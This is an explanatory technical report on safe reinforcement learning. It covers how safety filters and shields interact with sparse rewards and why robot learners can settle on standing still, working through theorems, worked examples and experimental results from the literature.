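# Why safety filters and sparse rewards can produce learners that do nothing useful

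## Learning by trial and error behind a safety filter

A robot arm can learn to hand a part to a person through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. Suppose the arm scores 1 when the person has taken the part and 0 at every other moment. A second program, called a safety filter (or often a "shield"), checks each movement before the motors carry it out and replaces any that could hurt the person with a safe one, often a full stop. After long training, the arm may only hold still, having never hit anyone or handed over a part.

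A passive policy like this avoids violations mainly by not attempting the task. It scores perfectly on a count of collisions, so it can mislead the robot's testers as well as disappoint its users. A learner could plausibly become passive for more than one reason, and the fix depends on the reason.

### States, actions and rewards

Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) simulated the handover in *Human-Robot Gym*, a benchmark on which they trained robot arms with and without an expert's help. Their state is what the learner can observe at one moment: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the part, and the positions of the person's hands. An action is a command to move the gripper a small distance and to open or close it. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is usually a neural network, and it often gives probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

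Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the learner's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most work discounts later rewards, so that the quantity to maximise, the return, is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the arm takes five actions a second, a handover after ten seconds (50 steps) adds about 0.61 to the return, and a handover after forty seconds adds about 0.13.

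The learner has to find out which actions are good by exploration, that is, by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Early in training, this amounts to nearly random movement. How much it learns from that depends on the reward. A dense reward gives feedback at almost every step, for instance a score that rises as the gripper nears its target. A sparse reward comes only when the task, or a large part of it, succeeds. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a pure case of sparse reward, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and describes such problems as inherently difficult to solve efficiently. The handover in *Human-Robot Gym* is slightly harder because the person needs a moment to approve the exchange, so the reward arrives some time after the action that earned it.

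### One control step behind a filter

Suppose the policy proposes to move the gripper ten centimetres toward the person's hand. The filter receives this proposal before the motors do. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into a monitor that decides whether the proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe from its current state, and a scheme for overriding the proposal when the monitor rejects it. The motors execute the proposal unchanged if it passes, or a different action if the filter intervenes. The learner then receives the new state and the reward.

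The monitor must check whether the system is in the safe set, the states from which it can stay out of failure forever. Checking only whether the arm is touching someone would miss states where a collision is already unavoidable, such as when a fast-moving arm is two centimetres from a hand. Wang and colleagues illustrate the safe set with a car on a race track. As the car speeds up, the safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

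Computing the safe set exactly is often impractical, so filters err on the side of caution. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the actions a filter can verify as safe are a subset of the actions that are safe. A sound filter never passes a dangerous action, but it may reject harmless ones. Filters range from permissive, rejecting few harmless actions, to conservative, rejecting many.

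Designers must also choose which action the learner records after the filter intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues describe storing the action the learner proposed, along with the reward and next state that the substituted action produced. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that algorithms which learn only from their current policy's own data need this form of record. The filter in effect becomes part of the environment. A reach to the left, a reach to the right and a lunge straight ahead may all end in the same stopped arm and a reward of zero, in which case the data would not distinguish a nearly correct reach from a hopeless one. Storing the substituted action instead describes the physical event correctly, but where the substitute is a stop, the learner's memory fills up with examples of stopping.

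### Four ways to build the filter

The first design always keeps a verified stopping trajectory in reserve. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), the policy might choose a new target five times a second, while the filter runs 250 times a second. On each cycle the filter plans one short step of the intended movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop. It then computes all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no human joint moves faster than two metres a second, and checks that the arm's path stays clear of that space. If it does, the arm takes the step. Otherwise the arm follows the braking manoeuvre that passed the check on the previous cycle. The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified stop to follow, so by induction it is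 safe for as long as it runs. However, the arm has to keep its distance from people. If braking takes a fifth of a second, a hand can travel forty centimetres in that time, and the arm has to treat all of that space as occupied. Safety here means that the arm has stopped before any contact, so a stationary arm remains safe even when a person walks into it, but a handover is impossible. Thumm, Trost and Althoff call this mode too restrictive for close interaction, and for handovers they use another, which slows the arm to five millimetres a second before contact.

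A control barrier function replaces the planned stop with a condition on speed. The designer finds a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it, and the filter permits only those actions for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, near the boundary only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. Take an arm whose speed the controller sets directly, a hand that does not move, and a rule that the gripper must stay at least ten centimetres away. Let $h$ be the distance to the hand minus 0.1 metres, and let $\alpha(h)$ be $h$ per second. At sixty centimetres the arm may approach at half a metre a second, at twenty centimetres at a tenth of a metre a second, and at ten centimetres it must stop. Among the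 permitted actions the filter picks the one closest to the proposal, which gives a smooth correction where the first design brakes. There is no general recipe for finding $h$, however, and Wang and colleagues note that the functions designers do find often describe a smaller safe set than the largest one possible. In the example the ten-centimetre margin forbids the handover however well the rest of the filter works.

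Choosing the nearest permitted action is known as projection, and it does not need a barrier function. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the constraint from data instead. They first let the system act at random for 1,000 episodes and train a network to predict how each action will change a safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall. During reinforcement learning a final layer on the policy then solves

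$$\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a \le C,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the proposed action, $c(s)$ the present measurement, $g(s)$ the learned sensitivity of the measurement to the action, and $C$ the limit. With a single active constraint the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic: subtract from the proposal just enough of its component along $g(s)$ to meet the limit. This needs no hand-built physical model, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that such a layer tries to prevent a violation only at the next step and does not guarantee safety beyond it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines projection with a fallback: the filter searches for the closest action that a learned safety function accepts, and if the search finds none it hands control to a learned fallback policy.

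Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy picks one. If a policy gives equal probability to five actions and the mask rules out two, each of the remaining three gets a probability of one third. The learner never proposes an unsafe action, so the recorded action is always the one taken. But the filter must identify all the safe actions in advance, whereas the other designs need to check only the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the filter can verify only one or a few actions as safe, the learner cannot explore and will not learn properly.

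The filter's design affects what the learner experiences. According to Krasowski and colleagues, projection concentrates exploration on the boundary of the safe actions, while replacing unsafe actions with a fixed failsafe action makes the learner sample that action more often than its policy would. Replacing them with a random safe action spreads exploration evenly. If an arm's failsafe action is to stop, always substituting that action therefore gives the learner a lot of practice at stopping.

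### Blocking actions and charging for violations

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses no filter. It attaches a cost to each violation and looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$ and $d$ is a budget. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many attempts, and it marks the main difference from a filter. If a collision costs 1, ends the attempt, and the budget is 0.01, then (leaving discounting aside) a policy that hits someone in one attempt out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. Dalal and colleagues reject an earlier method of this kind for their purposes because it keeps the policy within its limits only in expectation, when they need every visited state to be safe. The learner also has to commit violations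 before it can learn to avoid them. In return, the method works without a model of the system, which a filter with guarantees cannot do.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. With the best of several fixed penalties for violations, the drone still broke its constraints in 67 per cent of training steps. When they filtered its actions, started each attempt from a safe state and penalised the filter's corrections, the rate fell to 0.22 per cent. The gap is probably larger than on most tasks, because the drone's target path ran slightly outside the permitted region, so the reward encouraged violations.

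A safety filter does not by itself penalize the learner for proposing unsafe actions. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter-only setup, in which the filter changes which action the system executes but the task reward contains no safety term. The learner then has an incentive to avoid an intervention only if the intervention reduces its task reward. Many designers add an intervention penalty, which they subtract from the reward each time the filter intervenes, sometimes in proportion to the size of the correction. The penalty restores some of the incentive for safe behavior that a cost constraint would provide, while the filter continues to block dangerous actions.

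### Why standing still scores as well as trying

Suppose that every attempt so far has ended without a handover. Every return is zero, and so is the return from standing still. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and correct it after each step by an amount proportional to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If the estimates start at zero and the rewards are all zero, the correction is $0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$, and reaching for the person's hand stays level with doing nothing. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly, by making actions with high returns more probable, get no guidance either when all the returns are equal. Nothing depends on the number zero. Thumm and Althoff give a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal and 0 at the goal, and under that scheme too a failed attempt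 scores the same as an equally long period of rest.

A learner that has no information favouring either trying or standing still might keep waving the arm at random, and one accidental handover would tip it towards trying. But a small penalty can tip it towards standing still. Suppose an unskilled attempt succeeds once in a thousand times, after ten seconds. Its expected reward is 0.001 × 0.61, or about 0.0006. If the attempt also sets off one intervention with a penalty of 0.01, trying is worth about −0.009 and standing still is worth 0. A skilled arm would still earn about 0.6 after the same penalty, but the learner compares actions by the results of its current policy, and by that measure standing still is better.

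A policy may become passive because the filter is too restrictive and blocks movements the task requires, although *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance a learner can eventually reach. The reward may also be too rare, so that exploration almost never produces a success to learn from. Finally, the learner may learn inaction from the safety signal itself. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) write in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that high collision penalties "can discourage exploration". All three problems can affect the same robot. If a filter stops the arm short of the hand, handovers become rare, and a penalty on each stop then discourages the learner from reaching at all.

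## The view that a permissive filter costs nothing in the end

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac argue that a filter which blocks only what safety requires does not change the best achievable performance. They call it a misconception that taking actions away from a learner will leave it worse at its task. If they are right and a safe policy could do the task well, a learner that stays passive behind such a filter has not finished learning.

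### The perfect filter

The argument concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. Such a process has states, actions, discounted rewards, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Some states count as failures, and a policy is acceptable only if its probability of ever entering one is zero.

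The proof uses the whole safe set, also called the maximal safe set, $\Omega^*$. This is the largest set that contains no failure states and in which some policy can keep the system forever. If some policy could stay safe forever from a state outside $\Omega^*$, adding all the states from which that policy stays safe would produce a larger such set, contradicting the definition. So no policy can guarantee safety from outside $\Omega^*$, and a filter that keeps the system inside it does not restrict any policy that is always safe.

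In each state $s$ of $\Omega^*$, the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those after which every possible next state also lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter is a rule $\phi$ that turns each proposed action into an executed one and meets two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The condition on the left makes the filter safe, and the one on the right makes it as permissive as a safe filter can be. Neither condition determines which safe action should replace an unsafe one. A filter that turns every lunge into a full stop can be as perfect as one that slows the lunge to a harmless speed.

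The filtered decision process is the original problem with the filter built in. When the learner proposes $a$, the system moves and pays as if the learner had chosen $\phi(s,a)$:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes that every training attempt starts inside $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It then makes three claims:

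1. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever algorithm the designer uses and however bad its policies are.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any always-safe policy could earn. As training drives $\varepsilon$ to zero, the gap disappears.

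The safety claim follows by induction, since the system starts in $\Omega^*$ and no executed action takes it outside. The convergence claim holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so every step of an existing convergence proof still applies.

The claim about returns rests on a comparison in both directions. Every action that leaves the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can beat the best safe policy. The best safe policy, for its part, proposes only safe actions, which the filter passes unchanged, so it earns the same return behind the filter as without it. The two best returns must therefore be equal. Formally, the best achievable value $V$ in the filtered process satisfies

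$$V(s) = \sup_{a} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $\sup$ stands for the highest value that any action can approach. As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, so this is the same equation that defines the best value under the safety requirement. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution.

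Suppose an arm can stop, reach slowly or lunge, and these actions earn 0, 0.6 and 0.8 without a filter. The filter turns the lunge into a stop, so the learner gets returns of 0, 0.6 and 0 from them. The highest return is 0.6, which is also the most a safe policy could earn.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a small car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. Its reward at each step is proportional to how much closer it has moved to the target, with a bonus on arrival. In the Circle task, the reward is higher the closer the car stays to a circle and the faster it drives along it, and the car must not cross the wall. They ran each method five times, training for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

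They tested two filters, both with a fallback policy learned in simulation. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and passed the action only if the car could safely reach a near standstill. They trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. The baselines were SAC with no filter, where a violation ended the attempt, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which allows expected violations up to a set limit.

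The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline had. On Goal, both filtered learners matched unfiltered SAC, while CPO earned much less reward within the budget and caught up only after longer training. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter converged fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others. CPO earned almost no reward there within 150,000 steps, and even after converging it only matched unfiltered SAC.

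Neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based one rejects a safe action whenever its learned fallback cannot bring the car to rest in time, so the results suggest that an imperfect filter can be good enough. But both tasks reward the car for useful movement at every step, so a stationary learner has an immediate incentive to start driving. The comparison also leaves out the 2 million steps used to train the fallback and its safety estimate, twenty times the number allotted to Goal. However, a designer can reuse the filter for any number of tasks as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

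*FAITH* includes an experiment that comes closer to the theorem's conditions. An object moves along a line and must stay within one unit of the origin, while its reward rises towards two points outside that range. Its acceleration is limited, so simple physics gives the exact set of states from which it can still brake in time. A learner trained behind a filter built from this set earned an average return of −219.40, against −219.37 for the analytically optimal controller. Behind a cautious filter that ignored the limit on acceleration, the learner earned −241.39, about 10 per cent worse. The experiment supports the theorem and also shows that the choice of filter affects the learner's return.

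The same pattern appeared on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk at a commanded velocity without entering protected areas. An unfiltered policy stayed out of those areas in 80 per cent of 4,096 walks. The learned filter in *FAITH* raised that rate to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return. A simpler barrier filter matched that rate only at its two most cautious settings, where it kept 86 and 90 per cent of the return. Caution may not explain all of that loss, because the barrier filter corrected a walking policy that had never trained with it.

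### Filtering can also speed learning up

A filter that prevents crashes lets a learner spend its training on attempts that might succeed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone, using a filter that planned 20 control steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within its limits. The drone earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the target path, for a maximum return of 250. Learners with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than learners with neither, and needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to pass a return of 200. Adding a penalty on the filter's corrections gave the best final return, 214 compared with 200 for standard training, when the filter was active in both evaluations.

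The filter produced only some of these gains, because starting each attempt from a safe state also sped up convergence considerably. With all three changes, a training step took about five times as long, so a learner that needed 2.5 times fewer steps would still have needed about twice as much computing time. The overhead fell to roughly 15 per cent in a more detailed simulation, where the simulator took up most of the time. When policies trained in that simulation flew a real drone, the best filtered learner scored 316 out of a possible 375. Standard training scored 264 without a penalty for violations and 312 with one, so the filter's advantage over a sensible baseline was small.

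*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage in an obstacle course used to compare training methods. A policy that trained and ran behind a control barrier function reached the goal in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 random environments, compared with 51.4 per cent for an unfiltered policy. The filtered learner also converged faster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter had the same effect on a simulated drifting car. The filter made large corrections early on, when many attempts still ended prematurely, and smaller ones as the learner's proposed actions improved.

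The learner needs to experience the filter during training to benefit in this way. In a variant of the Circle task, *FAITH* reports a return of 19.2 for a policy that learned from the results of filtered actions and 9.0 for one that did not, though with only three training runs each. This comparison concerns the quality of the final policy, not the speed of learning, but it explains why adding a filter to a finished policy can make filters seem worse than they are. The policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the system jerk back and forth near the boundary of the safe set.

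Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose rewards already discourage passivity. The drone loses reward whenever it falls behind its target. The obstacle course of Yang and colleagues rewards every bit of progress and subtracts 10 for running out of time, compared with 1 for hitting an obstacle, so standing still would have been a very poor policy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with sparse reward, in which a learner crosses a slippery grid and receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava. Shielded learners reached high reward early with only a few violations, while an unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava. A filter can therefore help under sparse reward too, at least in a gridworld, where random steps reach the goal far more easily than random joint movements complete a handover.

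### Conditions that practice may not meet

The theorem describes what training converges to but doesn't estimate how long that takes, so it holds equally for a learner that needs a hundred attempts before its first success and one that needs a billion. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

The convergence claim also depends on the conditions that each algorithm already requires. The classic convergence proof for Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimates $Q(s,a)$, requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Oh and colleagues assume that such conditions still hold when the filter is in place. A perfect filter blocks no safe action, but if it replaces every unsafe action with a stop, random exploration may rarely get far from the starting position. The learner would then collect almost no data from states near the goal. Large neural networks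 rarely have a convergence guarantee even without a filter.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe another obstacle, which they call action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits an arm to 0.1 metres a second, and the best speed for the task is 0.05. Proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre a second all lead to the same movement and the same return, so an accurate estimate of the return is flat above the limit, and a policy that proposes 0.5 gets no indication that it should slow down. In their demonstration on a quadrotor held at a single state, the policy settled on an action that was still suboptimal after the filter had corrected it.

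The problem was milder in full training runs. On four tasks, including balancing a quadrotor and steering around obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence failures among learners that treated the filter as part of the environment. They attribute this to learned estimates never being accurate enough to be completely flat. Several runs did fail to converge when they built the filter into a deterministic policy and computed gradients through it, but that set-up differs from the filtered process in the theorem.

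A perfect filter is also hard to obtain. Exact methods for computing $\Omega^*$ do not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the car in Safety Gymnasium has at least 40 observation dimensions. Learned filters are approximations, and *FAITH* states that the theorem does not guarantee the performance of its deployed controller. Oh and colleagues say their result applies to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the proof requires a perfect one and does not bound how much a slightly imperfect one would reduce performance.

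By the same argument as the proof, a safe filter can block any number of safe actions without lowering the best achievable return, as long as it allows every action of at least one optimal safe policy. But wrongly blocking a single action can eliminate the entire return if every route to the goal depends on that action. The share of actions a filter blocks is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers the best achievable return.

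The guarantee applies to the policy only while the filter is in place. In Yang and colleagues' obstacle course, success fell from 98.8 to 38.7 per cent when they removed the filter after training.

### When doing nothing is the best policy

In one example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a six-cell corridor, and a person stands in cell 6. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches cell 5, where the person can take a part from it. At each step it can go forward, go back or stay. Each move carries an energy penalty of 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.9. The only dangerous action is the step from cell 5 into cell 6.

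A perfect filter blocks only that step. The robot can walk to cell 5 in four moves and stay there, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.73$ minus about 0.03 for energy, or roughly 0.69. A conservative filter that always keeps an empty cell between the robot and the person also blocks the step from cell 4 to cell 5, which puts the reward out of reach. Every policy that moves then earns less than zero, so the optimal policy is to stand still and earn exactly zero.

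More training cannot fix this. The theorem's convergence claim holds however permissive the filter is, because a conservative filter also produces an ordinary decision process with fixed rules. A reliable algorithm will therefore converge on standing still, and a better algorithm will do so sooner.

Standing still can be optimal even when the filter leaves a route to the goal. Suppose it leaves open a detour of forty moves. The discounted reward shrinks to about 0.016 and the energy penalties total about 0.10, so setting out is worth about −0.08 and standing still is again optimal. In this case the designer could make the trip worthwhile by discounting less steeply, reducing the energy penalty, or allowing a more direct route.

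A learner can behave the same way behind the perfect filter. If it has never reached cell 5, it has experienced only energy penalties, so it will prefer to stay in cell 1 even though a return of 0.69 is available. The learner has not finished learning, and better exploration would fix this. With three equally likely actions, a random four-step attempt reaches cell 5 once in 81 tries on average. If the goal were nineteen moves away and an attempt lasted nineteen steps, the chance would be about one in 1.2 billion. The theorem would still hold, but random exploration would almost never find the policy it guarantees.

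A designer cannot tell the two cases apart by watching the robot, because both policies stand still and neither breaks a rule. The designer can learn more by sending commands from a competent controller or a human operator through the same filter and scoring them with the same reward. If either completes the task and scores above zero, standing still is not optimal. If the filter stops them every time, it is the most likely cause, though failed attempts do not prove that no route exists. In a problem as small as the corridor, the designer can settle the question by computing the best return exactly.

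## The view that rare reward is the cause

The robot that stays in cell 1 could earn a return of 0.69 in four moves. Its filter already allows the whole route, so a looser filter would not help, but the robot has no success to learn from. On this view, passivity is mainly a failure of exploration, and a filter matters only because it affects how often the learner succeeds.

### Why equal returns teach nothing

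Many algorithms improve a policy by following a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters $\theta$ raises the expected return fastest. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, estimates this direction from a batch of $N$ attempts:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ and $G_i$ is the return of attempt $i$. The inner sum points towards parameters that make the actions of attempt $i$ more probable, and the return sets how strongly the update follows it. If every attempt in the batch returns zero, $g$ is exactly zero and the policy stays as it was.

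Any other constant return also leaves nothing once the algorithm subtracts the batch's average return from each $G_i$, as most implementations do. Without that subtraction the update is a sum of random pushes. If all actions really do earn the same, the pushes cancel over many batches, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

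Some algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates future returns. Errors in its estimates can change the policy even when every return is zero. However, *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) points out that these changes do not necessarily lead back to rewarding actions.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a batch of $N$ attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^N$. *I-SDPO* (2026) works this out for language models that learn from groups of 16 answers to the same prompt. When one answer in ten is correct, 18.5 per cent of the groups contain no correct answer, and when three in ten are correct, only 0.33 per cent do. For a robot arm whose unskilled attempts succeed once in a thousand times, about 98 per cent of batches of 16 would contain no success.

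Larger batches contain more successes, but the underlying gradient is small too. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that it shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, an attempt earns a nonzero return with probability $p$, and the inner sum has length at most $B$, then the average update has length at most $pB$.

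A zero update makes a policy passive only if something else, such as a penalty on energy use or interventions, favours rest. A filter that replaces most movement commands with a stop command can also keep an arm motionless, even though the policy continues to output movement commands.

### A random walk with and without a filter

Suppose a walker moves along positions 0 to 10, starting at 1. Position 0 is a hazard and position 10 is the goal. Each step goes left or right with equal probability, the attempt ends at either end, and only reaching the goal gives a reward.

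Let $p_n$ be the probability of reaching the goal before the hazard from position $n$. Then $p_0 = 0$, $p_{10} = 1$, and in between

$$p_n = \tfrac12 p_{n-1} + \tfrac12 p_{n+1}.$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line and $p_n = n/10$. The walker succeeds one time in ten when it starts from position 1.

Now add a perfect filter, which changes only the fatal step: a walker at 1 that tries to go left stays put. Let $T_n$ be the average number of steps to the goal from position $n$, with $T_{10} = 0$. At position 1,

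$$T_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 T_1 + \tfrac12 T_2, \quad\text{so}\quad T_1 - T_2 = 2.$$

At positions 2 to 9,

$$T_n = 1 + \tfrac12 T_{n-1} + \tfrac12 T_{n+1}, \quad\text{so}\quad T_n - T_{n+1} = 2 + (T_{n-1} - T_n).$$

The differences are therefore 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, and they add up to $T_1 = 90$. The walker now always reaches the goal, but takes 90 steps on average to cover a distance of nine. The filter prevents failure, but beyond position 1 the walker is still as likely to turn back as to go on. With the goal at position 100, the same calculation gives 9,900 steps.

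A time limit turns this wandering into missing reward. The chance that one attempt reaches the goal is then:

| Time limit | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 3% | 7% |
| 50 steps | 8% | 36% |
| None | 10% | 100% |

The filter helps at every limit, yet at 20 steps 93 per cent of the filtered attempts still earn nothing.

Without a time limit, the filter doesn't even reduce the experience needed in this example. An unfiltered attempt lasts nine steps on average and succeeds one time in ten, so it also takes an average of 90 steps to produce one success. The totals match because a walker that falls restarts at position 1, where the filter would have held it. The filter does prevent an average of nine falls per success, but it can also remove useful information. If each fall carried a penalty of 1 point, an unfiltered learner would soon find out that going left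 from position 1 is bad, which in this case also points it towards the goal. The filtered learner can't find this out from falling, because it never falls.

### Shields under partial observability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies six grid tasks with sparse rewards in which the robot sees only part of its situation. In the Obstacle task, for example, it must leave a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. The shield uses the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It tracks every state the robot might be in and masks any action that could lead to a violation or to a state from which the goal can't be reached.

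This shield helps with the task more than a pure safety filter would, because it rules out dead ends. Carr and colleagues prove that a policy which keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach the goal. As with the filtered walker, the guarantee puts no limit on how many steps this takes.

They trained REINFORCE for 5,000 attempts on each task. Without the shield, the learner broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 attempts per task. With the shield, it never did. The shield also sped up learning, most clearly in Obstacle. Without the shield, a random policy there lasted about 12 steps before crashing, and 95 per cent of its attempts ended with a large loss. With the shield, a random policy reached the exit after about 47 steps. These figures imply well over 200 steps of unshielded experience for each success, so in this task the shield did reduce the experience needed.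 The walker's only hazard is next to its starting point, whereas a crash in the maze can undo a lot of progress. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise attributes better learning under sparse reward to the longer attempts that a shield allows.

If the shield helps by making rewards more frequent, some of the benefit should remain after the shield is removed. Carr and colleagues tested this by withdrawing the shield after 1,000 attempts. The learner still performed better than one that had never had a shield. They attribute this to the learner having already experienced the reward. However, removing the shield abruptly led to 1,867 safety violations over the 5,000 attempts, while phasing it out gradually led to 27.

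The shield helped much less in Evade, where the robot has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. A random policy reached the door in about 1 per cent of attempts without the shield and 8 per cent with it, even though each attempt could last 350 steps. At 8 per cent, a batch of ten attempts still has a 43 per cent chance of including no successes. REINFORCE improved only marginally when Carr and colleagues added the shield. They note that the shield often did not restrict the robot's choice, so an overly cautious filter is a poor explanation for the slow learning in this task.

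In Refuel, by contrast, the shield itself could make reward rarer. A rover with uncertain movements has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield makes it turn back and recharge when going on might strand it. In very short attempts, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often did by risking running out of energy. The difference faded as Carr and colleagues allowed longer attempts. Because the same filter can prevent the rover from reaching the reward under one time limit and do little harm under another, it is hard to treat a restrictive filter and a rare reward as separate causes.

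Another of their tests suggests that sparse reward is not the only cause. When they let the learner observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the optimal policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The rewards were as sparse as before, but the learner could now tell which situation had led to them, so part of the difficulty had come from its incomplete view of the state. Rewarding progress towards the goal also sped up early learning, though it sometimes harmed the final policy.

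### When many proposals become one action

Action aliasing, in which several proposed actions become the same executed action, can weaken the learning signal even when rewards are plentiful. Suppose an arm chooses a forward and a sideways speed, and the filter caps the forward speed at 0.1 metres a second. Projection turns the proposals (0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) all into (0.1, 0.2). In general, proposals that share an outcome lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe region. At a corner where two limits meet, all the proposals in a wedge are mapped to the same point.

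In an analysis published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting such a filter to a learner. One is to safeguard the environment by building the filter into it, as in the filtered decision process. The critic then evaluates what the learner proposes.

A designer who safeguards the policy makes the filter the policy's last layer. The critic evaluates only executed actions, and the learner works out how a change in its proposal would change the action that comes out of the filter. For a single flat limit, the matrix that describes this effect is

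$$J = I - n n^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $n$ is a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the limit. In the example $n = (1, 0)$. If the critic favours lowering both speeds equally, its gradient is proportional to $(-1, -1)$, and multiplying by $J$ leaves $(0, -1)$. The update corrects the sideways speed and ignores the forward one. *SAFTER* (2026) describes the same loss in its own filter. It includes a variant that replaces $J$ with the identity matrix when computing the update, which keeps the missing component while the robot still executes the corrected action.

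Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safeguard is part of the environment or part of the policy, but learning can differ. Errors in the critic's estimates can lessen the effect of aliasing in a safeguarded environment, but safeguarding a deterministic policy removes part of the gradient however accurate the critic is. The two designs produce identical updates for algorithms that use a stochastic policy and a critic that values only states, because such a critic does not take the action as input.

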